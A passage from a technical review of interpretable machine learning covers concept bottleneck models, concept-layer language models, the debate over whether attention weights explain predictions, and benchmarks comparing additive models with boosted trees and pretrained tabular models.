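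Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that leakage is benign when it stays separate from the part that a correction changes, and that an accurate model with a partial explanation is better than an inaccurate one without leakage. This is convincing for users who mainly want to correct the model, but less so for those who want to check its reasoning. The comparison covers only the largest weights, and the gain of 26 points must come from information outside the 22 concepts. If that information is a shortcut, such as the background of the photograph, users will not see it in the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a real concern but considers them a problem of deep networks in general.

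### Concepts proposed by language models

Labelling 112 concepts on thousands of photographs is expensive, so researchers have automated it. A language model proposes the concepts, and a vision-language model scores how well each one fits an image. *Graph Integrated Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) does this and trains its network's concept scores to agree with the vision-language model's. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the fixed list of concepts with several captions for each image, which an existing multimodal model writes and the classifier works from. Espinosa Zarlenga points out that models with generated concepts still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, which suggests that their lists leave out useful information. These models also depend on a general model that covers the field, which may not exist for specialised tasks.

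Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) built a concept-based text classifier in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*. They asked ChatGPT for concepts typical of each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. A smaller model then scored how similar each text was to each concept. Because these scores were often wrong, Sun and colleagues set a concept's score to zero whenever the text belonged to a different class from the concept. They trained the concept layer on the corrected scores, then trained a sparse linear layer to make the decision.

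| Texts | Without correction | With correction | Ordinary model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 90.1% | 94.1% | 94.6% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| News | 90.1% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 98.3% | 99.3% | 99.2% |

The correction closes most of the gap with the ordinary model, but it uses each review's label to set the concept scores. A favourable review that complains about prices gets a training score of zero for "overpriced" because ChatGPT proposed that concept for negative reviews. The unit therefore learns something closer to "overpriced, in a review that is negative overall".

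Sun and colleagues tested the names by showing people each concept with the texts that activated it most. Average agreement on a scale of 1 to 5 was 4.12, against 2.75 for an earlier approach in which a language model labels the texts directly. On film reviews, both scored 3.47. This test can't detect the problem with "overpriced", because the texts that activate the unit most are probably negative reviews that do complain about prices. Deleting the concept, a more demanding test, changed 2,726 Yelp predictions from negative to positive. A separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in 79% of those reviews. In the other 21%, either that model missed the complaint or the unit had responded to something else.

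*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak extra information about the label, and proposes a leakage score for the whole bottleneck. The method ranks the concepts by how closely their true values follow the label. Starting with the least related, it checks whether the model's concept values predict the label better than the true values do. This requires true concept values, which automated methods were meant to make unnecessary.

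### Language models with a concept layer

Generating text is harder than classifying it, because no short list of concepts covers everything needed to choose the next word. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual solution as adding a side channel and training it to hold no information about the concepts. Sun and colleagues did this with Llama 3, a language model with eight billion parameters. They trained a small classifier to detect the concepts in the side channel while training the side channel to make the classifier fail.

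Their concepts were the classes of each dataset, 14 at most. To steer the model, they set the unit for one concept to a high value and all the others to zero, then checked whether the generated text belonged to the chosen class. They also measured perplexity, or how unpredictable the text is to another language model. Lower values usually mean more fluent writing.

| Texts | Steering success, ordinary side channel | Steering success, cleaned side channel | Perplexity, cleaned side channel | Perplexity, ordinary Llama 3 |
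| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 57% | 82% | 116.2 | 84.7 |
| Yelp reviews | 69% | 95% | 13.0 | 6.6 |
| News | 52% | 85% | 18.3 | 12.5 |
| Encyclopaedia entries | 21% | 76% | 37.6 | 41.5 |

Perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews and rose by over a third on two other datasets. Sun and colleagues still describe the perplexities as similar, since garbled text can have a perplexity of about 500.

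The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, which Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built from scratch at the company Guide Labs. It also has eight billion parameters, but over 33,000 named concepts. An automated system proposed the concepts and labelled more than a trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text with them. Just before choosing a token, the model replaces its internal vector with the sum

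Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ + Σⱼ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Here kᵢ is the strength of named concept i and Kᵢ is its vector, uⱼ and Uⱼ are the strength and vector of unnamed concept j, and ε is the residual that the concepts don't capture. The final step is linear, so a user can calculate exactly how much each concept added to a token's score. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at once.

The concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of these contributions, and the residual accounts for the rest. But that figure combines named and unnamed concepts, and the model has three times as many unnamed ones, so it doesn't show how much of the output a person could interpret. Madsen and colleagues tried removing the residual but restored it because performance dropped too far. They don't claim that people can understand the whole model, because its earlier layers remain opaque, as in a prototype network.

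The evidence on the names is mixed too. People rated how well names fitted words typical of each concept in the training text, giving the automated names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50. These ratings support the list of concepts but don't test the vectors that the model learned for them. A language model compared each name with the tokens that its vector promotes most, and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

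Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard tests, while six older open models of similar size scored between 48.2% and 67.3%. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of tests, against 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. The other models had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so the gap reflects both the concept layer and less training. To separate the two effects, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the layer. They report that the layer lowers performance by a small amount that stays the same as models grow. But the smallest of these models are weak evidence about Steerling-8B, because the concept layer made up about 89% of their parameters, compared with 4% in Steerling-8B.

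Steering a model through its concepts remains imperfect. In an early version, about a third of the concepts tested never activated, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Additional training raised the average score for expressing the chosen concept from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the score for writing quality from 0.97 to 1.06. When the researchers instead described the concept in the prompt, the early version scored 0.91 for expression but 1.59 for quality.

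### Naming the features after training

For tabular data, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, reverse the order, letting the network find its own features and describing them afterwards. They train an ordinary network and then a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites the network's last hidden vector h as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary:

ĥ = Mᵀ · ReLU(Mh + b)

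The matrix M and the vector b are learned. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so many features are inactive for any one case. The network's final layer, with weights W, is also linear, so the two steps combine into one set of weights, WMᵀ, that links each feature directly to the prediction. A rule learner then searches for a short rule that picks out cases in which a feature is strongly active.

XNNTab beat both logistic regression and a single decision tree on six of seven datasets and tied with logistic regression on the seventh. The comparison used the F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The largest gain was in recognising phases of hand gestures, where XNNTab scored 0.634 and the tree 0.448. XGBoost, a black-box model made of boosted trees, beat XNNTab on six of the seven datasets. Elhadri and colleagues did not include an explainable boosting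 machine, which would have been a stronger interpretable competitor.

The rules only partly describe the features. In a model that predicts income, the rule for one feature is "aged 20 or under and working at most 24 hours a week", but it covers only 43% of the people who strongly activate that feature. Some features that influence predictions have no rule. The number of active features per prediction ranges from about three for spam emails to 115 for types of forest. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge that the rules are a post hoc explanation. They are found after training and only approximate what each feature means, although the weighted sum of features is exact.

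## Do attention weights show why a model made its prediction?

An attention layer computes a weighted sum, as a linear model does, but its weights change with each input. Bahdanau and colleagues introduced the method in 2014 for machine translation, and it soon spread to most networks that process text.

Suppose a network has to decide whether the phrase "very good film" is positive. It turns each word into a vector, and a learned scoring function gives each vector a score. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

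αᵢ = exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ)

The layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results. Real vectors contain many numbers, but here each has only one:

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Vector | Weight × vector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| very | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| good | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 3 | 2.01 |
| film | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 2.25, which the logistic formula converts into a 90% chance that the phrase is positive.

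Even in this example, a word's weight differs from its contribution to the total. "Good" has 67% of the weight but supplies 89% of the total, because its vector is also the largest. The weights still looked like a convenient explanation because the network has to compute them anyway, they add up to 100%, and a program can shade each word by its weight to show what the network "attended to".

### A contribution for every diagnosis

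Attention suits medical records because a doctor wants to know which past events raised a patient's risk. A recurrent neural network processes a record one visit at a time and updates a hidden vector that summarises the visits so far. Attention weights on these hidden vectors reveal little about any single visit, since each vector also contains information about other visits.

Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, therefore kept the vectors simple and used recurrent networks only to compute the weights. Every code for a diagnosis, drug or procedure has a learned vector eₖ, and the vector vⱼ for visit j is the sum of the vectors of its codes. Two recurrent networks read the visits from the latest to the earliest. One gives each visit a single weight αⱼ. The other gives it a list of weights βⱼ, one for each number in the visit's vector, and these can be negative. The score for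 heart failure is

w · Σⱼ αⱼ(βⱼ ⊙ vⱼ) + b

where ⊙ multiplies two lists item by item, and w and b are learned. Once the weights are known, only multiplication and addition remain, so the score splits exactly into a constant and one contribution per code:

contribution of code k in visit j = αⱼ w · (βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

Choi and colleagues tested RETAIN on 3,884 patients who developed heart failure and 28,903 who did not, using records from the preceding 18 months. Its AUC was 0.8705, compared with 0.8706 for an ordinary recurrent network and 0.8624 for a recurrent network with standard attention. Logistic regression reached 0.7900, but its input was only how many times each code appeared in the records, not the order of the codes.

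Choi and colleagues examined how much each medical code contributed to the prediction for one patient with heart failure. Old codes for skin problems added almost nothing, while recent codes for heart disease contributed the most, and the predicted risk was 24.7%. Reversing the order of the visits lowered it to 9.0%. Adding two heart drugs to the original record lowered it to 21.7%, which they took as a sign that the right drugs can reduce the risk. But a lower prediction doesn't show that the drugs reduce the risk, just as a model that predicts a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma doesn't show that asthma protects them.

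The contributions are also calculated with the weights held fixed. Deleting a code that contributes 0.6 won't necessarily lower the score by 0.6, because both recurrent networks would then process a different record and could change the weight of every visit. RETAIN shows exactly how the parts of a prediction add up, but not why the two networks gave each visit its weight.

### Masks that switch features off

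*TabNet* (Arık and Pfister, 2019) applies attention to the columns of a table. At each of several steps, a mask gives every feature a weight, and each case gets its own masks. The network multiplies the features by these weights and passes the result through further layers. The final prediction combines the outputs of all the steps.

The masks use sparsemax instead of softmax because sparsemax often produces weights of exactly zero, which softmax never does. For the scores 1, 2 and 0 in the film example, sparsemax gives weights of 0, 1 and 0. TabNet also discourages repeated use of a feature. Before each new mask, it multiplies each feature's score by γ − m for every earlier step, where m is the feature's weight at that step. Setting γ to 1 is meant to confine each feature to a single step, and higher values allow more reuse.

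A zero in a mask shows that the feature passes nothing into that step, but a positive weight is much less informative. A feature with a weight of 0.1 has a larger effect than one with a weight of 0.9 if later layers multiply the first by 5 and the second by 0.1. Arık and Pfister acknowledge that a weight would equal a feature's importance only if the later processing were linear. Their overall importance score adjusts for the size of each step's output, but not for what happens to individual features within the step. A feature can also influence the prediction indirectly, since the network uses the features from one step to choose the mask for the next.

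TabNet's masks found the right features in simple tests. In one artificial dataset, a single feature determines which of two groups of features matters, and TabNet gave almost no weight to features outside these groups. Arık and Pfister used ten million training cases for this demonstration because the masks were less sharp with the 10,000 cases used to measure accuracy. In a mushroom dataset, where odour alone identifies the edible ones more than 98.5% of the time, TabNet gave odour 43% of the total importance, while several post hoc methods gave it less than 30%.

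*InterpreTabNet* (2024) argues that TabNet often spreads the weight for one case over several overlapping masks, with no obvious way to reconcile them. To fix this, it rewards masks that differ from one another. Researchers still use the original masks as explanations. *Prostate-VarBench* (2025), for example, adds them up to show which of 56 features influenced the classification of genetic variants in prostate cancer.

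### The dispute of 2019

By 2019, many papers presented attention weights as insights into a model's reasoning. Jain and Wallace tested this claim on neural networks for text in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction.

Their main measure of a word's importance was the gradient, which is how quickly the output changes as the word's input changes. They compared the two rankings of words with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. They did this for a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions and for a simpler model in which each word's vector depends on that word alone. Where the table gives a range, the value differed between labels.

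| Task | Recurrent network | Words processed separately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Posts about hockey or baseball | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia from hospital notes | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 |

The recurrent network's attention weights also agreed only weakly with the change in output when each word was deleted in turn. Jain and Wallace conceded that a long tail of unimportant words could lower τ. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was on average more than 0.2 higher.

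Next they changed the attention weights of trained networks without changing anything else. Shuffling the weights at random often barely changed the prediction, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01. In one negative film review, the network had given "waste" a high weight. The search found weights that emphasized "was" instead, and the prediction stayed the same. Diabetes detection was an exception. When the network found evidence of the disease, changing the weights did change the prediction, probably because it depended on a few telling words.

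Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used a less demanding test. They checked only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance, whatever those vectors represent. They removed vectors by setting their weights to zero and rescaling the rest. For networks that attend to whole sentences, neither removing the top-weighted sentence nor removing a random one changed the decision in 84% to 90% of cases. This is only weak evidence against attention, because a text about sport may mention sport in every sentence.

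In their more telling test, they removed vectors one after another until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. In 10 of 16 networks, ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight needed fewer removals for most texts than ranking by the weights themselves. In all 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. These networks all mixed information between neighbouring words or sentences before the attention layer. In networks without this mixing, the weights did about as well as the gradients or better.

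### Four tests in reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but objected to the altered weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model, so it might never produce the weights chosen by an outside search. The search also had many ways to alter the weights, because an average film review in the data has 179 words, each with its own weight, and the network condenses them into a single output.

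Wiegreffe and Pinter first tested whether attention mattered at all. On two news tasks, giving every word an equal weight lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01. They dropped those tasks because weights that a model does not need cannot explain much. They then trained eight networks from different random starts to see how much the weights vary naturally. The weights varied widely for patients without diabetes, which makes the altered weights found for such patients less surprising.

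Another test took the weights from a trained network and imposed them on a simple model that processes each word separately. If the weights identify useful words, they should help this model too. For the last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole rival networks, called adversaries, to minimise

(difference in predictions) − λ · (difference in attention weights)

This forces the adversary to produce its unusual weights itself, with one set of parameters for all texts. The adversaries could match the original networks' F1 scores to within 0.01 while using quite different weights. But the weights of adversaries trained with λ = 0.001 were mostly poor guides for the simple model:

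| Task | Original network | Original network, equal weights | Simple model, equal weights | Simple model, original network's weights | Simple model, adversary's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 |

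Ordinary training therefore produces weights that contain information about which words matter for the task. The comparison is somewhat biased against the adversaries, because it used those with λ = 0.001, whose weights had moved further from the originals than the weights of adversaries that matched the original models' accuracy. On the diabetes dataset, the λ = 0.001 adversary's own F1 score had already fallen to 0.690.

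The test does not show that the original network relied on the highlighted words. The adversary for film reviews scored 0.905 even though its weights were nearly useless to the simple model, so the information it needed must have reached the output some other way, presumably through the hidden vectors. If one network can predict well with misleading weights, users need more than good predictions to trust another network's weights.

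Wiegreffe and Pinter argue more broadly that attention offers one of several possible explanations. If users want a plausible account, alternatives do no harm, and researchers can test plausibility by asking people. If users want a faithful account of how the model links words to predictions, Wiegreffe and Pinter agree that the adversaries are a reason for caution. The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. An inherently interpretable model has to provide a faithful account, because post hoc methods already provide plausible ones.

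Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of task. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) found that attention hardly affects accuracy when a network classifies a single text, and warned against generalising from such tests. According to a review, *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the same study found that attention weights agreed with other measures of importance in tasks with two texts. Jain and Wallace's figures fit this pattern only in part. Agreement was somewhat higher on average for pairs of sentences than for film reviews, but it was lower for questions about news articles, which also involve two texts. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (2022), which reports a series of experiments with people, firmly rejected using attention to explain models.

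### Different weights, same output

The film example shows why several sets of weights can fit the same prediction. Weights of 0, 0.75 and 0.25 also give 0 × 1 + 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0 = 2.25, but they make "very" appear irrelevant and "film" appear to matter. "Good" still appears to be the most important word in every solution, because it always has at least 62.5% of the weight.

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives a general proof that different attention weights can produce the same output in transformers, the networks behind modern language models, which stack many attention layers. Let a be the list of weights for one position and T the matrix with one row for each token's vector, so that the output is aT. If there are at least two more tokens than numbers in each vector, some non-zero list ã satisfies ãT = 0 and has entries that add up to zero.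 Adding a small multiple of ã to a then changes the weights but not the output. In BERT, a transformer from Google with 64 numbers per vector at this stage, such alternative weights generally exist for any text of more than 65 tokens.

Brunner and colleagues suggested subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. In BERT's middle layers, the raw weights peak at a marker that separates sentences. The subtraction removes this peak, so a heat map of the raw weights would highlight something irrelevant.

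Their proof treats the vectors as fixed and considers which weights would produce the same output. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a transformer computes its weights from other vectors, called keys and queries, so the weights cannot take arbitrary values. The size of the keys affects whether alternative weights are possible. The existence of alternatives is also the lesser problem, since the network did use the reported weights.

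### When a word's vector is no longer about that word

Mixing between words in earlier layers makes attention weights even more misleading. If those layers have already spread the meaning of "good" across the phrase, the three vectors might be 2.2, 2.3 and 2.2, and any weights would give a total between 2.2 and 2.3. A high weight on "film" would accurately reflect the calculation, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the word "film" made the phrase positive.

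The mixing of information between words before the attention layer explains much of the 2019 evidence. Attention weights agreed far more closely with gradients when Jain and Wallace processed each word separately, and Serrano and Smith's networks changed their decisions much sooner without this mixing.

Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each input token contributes to the vector at its own position in BERT. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. By the last two layers, another token was the largest contributor at 30% of positions. The original token's median share was still well above an equal share, which would be under 2% because the sentences averaged 58 tokens, and a simple linear transformation of the final vectors identified 93% of the original tokens. The vector for "film" can therefore still be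 recognisable even though most of its content comes from the rest of the sentence.

The dispute remains unsettled for transformers. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments, and instead compares attention with post hoc methods mathematically. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) still counts attention among the self-interpretable designs, but lists studies in which the weights did not match the importance of the features. The fixes it describes include training the weights to stay stable when the input changes slightly, reducing the overlap between hidden vectors, and teaching the network to attend to words that people have marked as relevant. The last of these could make the weights more plausible without making them more faithful. Steerling-8B, the 2026 language model, bases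 its explanations on its concept layer instead of on attention.

### A transformer with readable curves

For tabular data, Thielmann, Reuter and Säfken (2025), in *Beyond Black-Box Predictions*, avoided the mixing problem by reading the features before it starts. A tabular transformer turns each feature into a vector and then combines the vectors in attention layers. Their model, NAMformer, also sends each unmixed vector to its own one-layer network, which outputs a single number. The prediction is

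g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ) + G(x₁, …, xₚ)

Each f is a shape function, as in a generalized additive model. G is the output of the full transformer, which nobody can read.

Because G can represent almost anything, it could also absorb the effects of single features and leave the curves meaningless. NAMformer therefore drops terms at random during training, so that the curves sometimes have to predict without G. Thielmann and colleagues derived a limit on each curve's error from the rounds in which every other term drops out and that curve has to predict the outcome alone. In their simulations, each term had a 10% chance of dropping out. If the terms drop out independently and there are eight features, any given curve is left alone about once in a hundred million rounds. The limit therefore gives little assurance in practice, and the support for the curves comes from experiments.

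In those experiments, the outcome was a sum of single-feature effects plus the product of all the features. With nine features, the average R² between the learned and true curves (1 is a perfect match) was 0.83 for the best version of NAMformer and 0.33 for an explainable boosting machine. The product term favours NAMformer, since a model limited to single features and pairs cannot represent it. On real data, NAMformer was about as accurate as the same transformer without the curves.

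The curves are also easy to misread because, according to the theory, each one approaches the average outcome at a given value of its feature, including the effects of anything correlated with it. If a dataset recorded the same temperature twice, both curves would show the full effect of a fever. G would have to subtract the excess, so a user who saw only the curves would count the fever twice.

### Which attention models qualify

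The simplest attention model has the strongest claim to being inherently interpretable. Each word has a fixed vector and a fixed score, and the final step is linear, so a user could look up each word's vector and score and work out any prediction by hand, as in the film example. However, the model ignores word order. Serrano and Smith's networks of this type were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than matching recurrent networks on their four datasets.

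RETAIN is partly interpretable, because its contributions add up exactly but its weights come from opaque networks. Whether NAMformer is interpretable depends on G, the part of the score that users can't read. If the curves add 1.2 to a patient's score and G subtracts 2.0, the curves show an increase even though the total falls by 0.8, so users should see the size of G with every prediction. TabNet's masks can show which features enter each step, but not what the network does with them. Ordinary transformers and recurrent networks with attention are not inherently interpretable. Their attention weights can suggest where to look for an explanation, which a user can then test by changing the input and watching the prediction.

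## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

Rudin and colleagues hold that there is no general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In 2021, they wrote that interpretable models are not usually less accurate than black boxes, even on a fixed dataset, and that most algorithms predict about equally well on tabular data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recounts an older, more modest finding by Hand that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

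The opposing view is that constraining a model must reduce its accuracy. Restricting training to part of a model family never lowers the minimum loss it can reach on the training data, and usually raises it. But on new cases, a constrained model may do better because it has less freedom to fit noise.

Some model families cannot represent certain patterns, however much data is available. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that generalized additive models (GAMs) perform worse where interactions among many features dominate, although they remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets. In an extreme case, a label is 1 when an odd number of three yes-or-no features are present, and all eight combinations are equally common. Knowing any two features leaves the label at 50–50, so an additive model with pair terms can only guess, while a decision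 tree with eight leaves can classify every case correctly.

### A fixed dataset or a whole project

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare. A benchmark trains every model on the same fixed data and measures error once. Rudin and colleagues object that in a real project, people can read an interpretable model, notice a fault in the data, correct it and retrain. In a project on New York's power grid, such corrections improved accuracy more than the choice of algorithm did.

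Benchmarks cannot measure the gain from finding data faults by reading a model, and careful benchmarks remove some of the opportunity for it by excluding faulty datasets. For *TabArena*, a new public benchmark, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets by hand and kept 51. They rejected the others for reasons including poor quality and leaks, in which the features give away the answer. A readable model might have exposed some of the same faults.

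The evidence for the benefit is still limited to individual cases, such as the power grid and the pneumonia records with heart rates entered as 0. A post hoc explanation of a black box might have worked in those cases too. The benchmarks test only the narrower claim about fixed data. A fair test of the benefit would be to give several teams the same uncorrected records and different kinds of model, then compare their final predictions.

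### Additive models against neural networks and boosted trees

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2026), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers that had applied both generalised additive models (GAMs) and neural networks to the same real data, covering 430 datasets. Those papers' authors judged the neural network better on 27% of the datasets, the GAM better on 19% and the two equal on 9%. They gave no clear verdict on the rest, often because they were more interested in another method.

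The reviewers then analysed the reported errors, using

log(error of the GAM / error of the network)

where the error is the root-mean-square error, 1 − R² or 1 − AUC. A GAM with an AUC of 0.85 and a network with 0.90 give log(0.15/0.10) = 0.41, and any positive value favours the network. Neither kind of model was consistently better. On AUC, GAMs had an advantage on datasets of up to 350 cases until about 2017. Networks had a slight one on datasets of 2,800 or more, which faded by 2015.

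The review is less informative about modern black boxes than its size suggests. Among the papers that reported these figures, the median dataset had 1,400 cases and seven features, and the median network had only 21 parameters. Differences between papers accounted for 76% to 97% of the variation that the reviewers' statistical models left unexplained, so the results depended heavily on who ran the comparison and how. GAMs clearly perform about as well as the small networks that ecologists and engineers have often used.

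In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven types of GAM with five stronger black-box models, including random forests, XGBoost and CatBoost (both boosted-tree programs), on ten classification and ten regression datasets. The GAMs were competitive in accuracy, though 20 datasets are too few to establish small differences. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that two of the GAMs, the explainable boosting machine (EBM) and a neural model called IGANN, had the best balance of accuracy and interpretability. Kraus, who co-wrote the Kruschel benchmark, also helped design IGANN.

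In *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues ran the largest test of a single additive design. Their model, CoGA2M, builds its curves and pair terms from splines at three levels of detail. They ran it without tuning on the 300 datasets of TALENT, a benchmark with existing results for about 30 other methods. CoGA2M ranked 11th of 29 for regression and 7th of 32 for both two-class and many-class problems, close to the leading boosted trees.

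CoGA2M includes a term for every pair of features, so a model with 30 features has 435 heat maps, although a penalty shrinks the weak ones. Its rank therefore shows how well an additive model with pairwise terms can perform, but not how well a model that someone could read in an afternoon would perform.

### Pretrained models have widened the gap

TabArena includes EBMs and a newer type of black box, the pretrained tabular model. The best known is TabPFN, a transformer trained in advance on many artificial datasets. A user gives it the labelled cases together with the new ones, and it predicts the missing labels in a single pass, with no further training. The user has no separate model of their data to inspect, only one large network that takes the whole table as input.

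TabArena ranks methods by Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess. The chance that one method beats another on a dataset is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

so a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. A default random forest has a rating of 1,000. Elo counts a tiny win the same as a large one, so the leaderboard also reports improvability, the average percentage by which the best method on each dataset reduces a given method's error. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, published the leaderboard as it stood on 31 October 2026. These are the best settings of some of its methods:

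| Method | Elo | Chance of beating the EBM | Improvability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained) | 1,957 | 98% | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (pretrained) | 1,859 | 97% | 7.6% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 70% | 16.7% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 20.6% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 39% | 22.7% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

EBMs did better than random forests, which are the black box in many of the comparisons that favour interpretable models. EBMs usually lost to boosted trees, but mostly by small margins. Judging by the improvability figures, LightGBM's error was about 4% lower than the EBM's, and Kumo-Tabular's was about 17% lower. These are rough estimates, because averages of percentages do not convert exactly.

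The EBM's chance of losing to CatBoost was 64% on the 38 classification datasets but 89% on the 13 regression datasets. The comparison may also slightly overstate how accurate a readable EBM is. Even with default settings, TabArena averages the predictions of eight models trained on different parts of the data, and the best EBM entry also combines models with different settings.

The accuracy gap between EBMs and the best available models has widened since 2021. LightGBM, CatBoost and EBMs all existed by then, and the better of the first two now leads the EBM by 156 Elo points. The best pretrained model leads it by 703. Every method ran with recent software, so the 156-point lead only approximates what a test in 2021 would have found, but the direction of change is clear. Much of the change is recent. The model described in *TabPFN-3* (May 2026) has a rating of 1,626, and its successor in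 *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026) has 1,859. TabPFN-3 also trains faster than tuned CatBoost, needing 2.4 seconds per 1,000 cases on the classification datasets against CatBoost's 1,373.

Rudin and colleagues' statement that most algorithms perform similarly on tabular data was roughly true when they made it. It no longer holds when the comparison includes the best pretrained models, at least on data like TabArena's.

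### When new cases differ from the training data

TabArena splits its datasets into training and test cases at random, so the two resemble each other. Cheng and colleagues also report results on BeyondArena, whose 142 datasets include some that test a model on later periods or on groups absent from its training data. On classification, TabPFN-3.5 led CatBoost by 445 Elo points on TabArena, an expected win rate of 93%, but by 208 on BeyondArena, an expected win rate of 77%. BeyondArena's leaderboard does not include EBMs, so it does not show whether their deficit also shrinks.

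Dimitriadis and colleagues tested an additive model, CoGA2M, and LightGBM on shifted data. They took regression datasets with only numerical features and removed all the cases from one region in the middle of the data, using a search for regions where prediction would be hardest. They then trained both models on the remaining cases and tested them on the missing region. They dropped 18 of the 40 datasets they had prepared, mostly because neither model could predict the missing region at all.

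On the remaining 22 datasets, both models did worse than on ordinary test data, but CoGA2M's R² fell by 0.25 less on average (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.49). Two datasets, on laptop prices and US Treasury rates, account for more than 60% of the combined advantage across the 22. The median advantage was only 0.12, though CoGA2M had the smaller fall on 18 datasets.

The advantage probably comes from smooth curves rather than readability. A spline continues its trend across a gap in the data, while a tree predicts the same value until its next split. An EBM also builds its curves from trees, so it may do no better than LightGBM in such a test.

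### Shorter models lose more

A four-line rule list can assign only four different risks, and a five-item score perhaps a dozen, while an EBM can give almost every patient a different risk. Where the true risk varies smoothly or depends on many features, the shorter models must lose some of that detail.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compared 16 interpretable methods on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, limiting ordinary decision trees to six levels. In regression, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best. IGANN came next, then decision trees some way behind, and linear models did worst. In classification, the EBM had only a slight lead and most methods' results overlapped, so a small tree is often only slightly less accurate than an EBM for yes-or-no decisions.

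TabArena has no entries for single decision trees, rule lists or risk scores. Elhadri and colleagues compared two simple models with XGBoost on seven datasets. The figures are F1 scores, averaged over the classes:

| Task | Logistic regression | Single tree | XGBoost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit risk | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customers leaving | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| Income | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.815 |
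| Spam | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.957 |
| Car evaluation | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Forest type | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.942 |
| Hand gestures | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

The better of the two simple models was within 0.05 of XGBoost on five datasets, but trailed it by 0.10 on forest types and 0.19 on gestures. The better model differed between datasets, so someone who tried only logistic regression would have concluded that simple models fail badly on cars. Exact search would not close the larger gaps, since optimal trees beat greedy trees of the same depth by only one or two percentage points on average.

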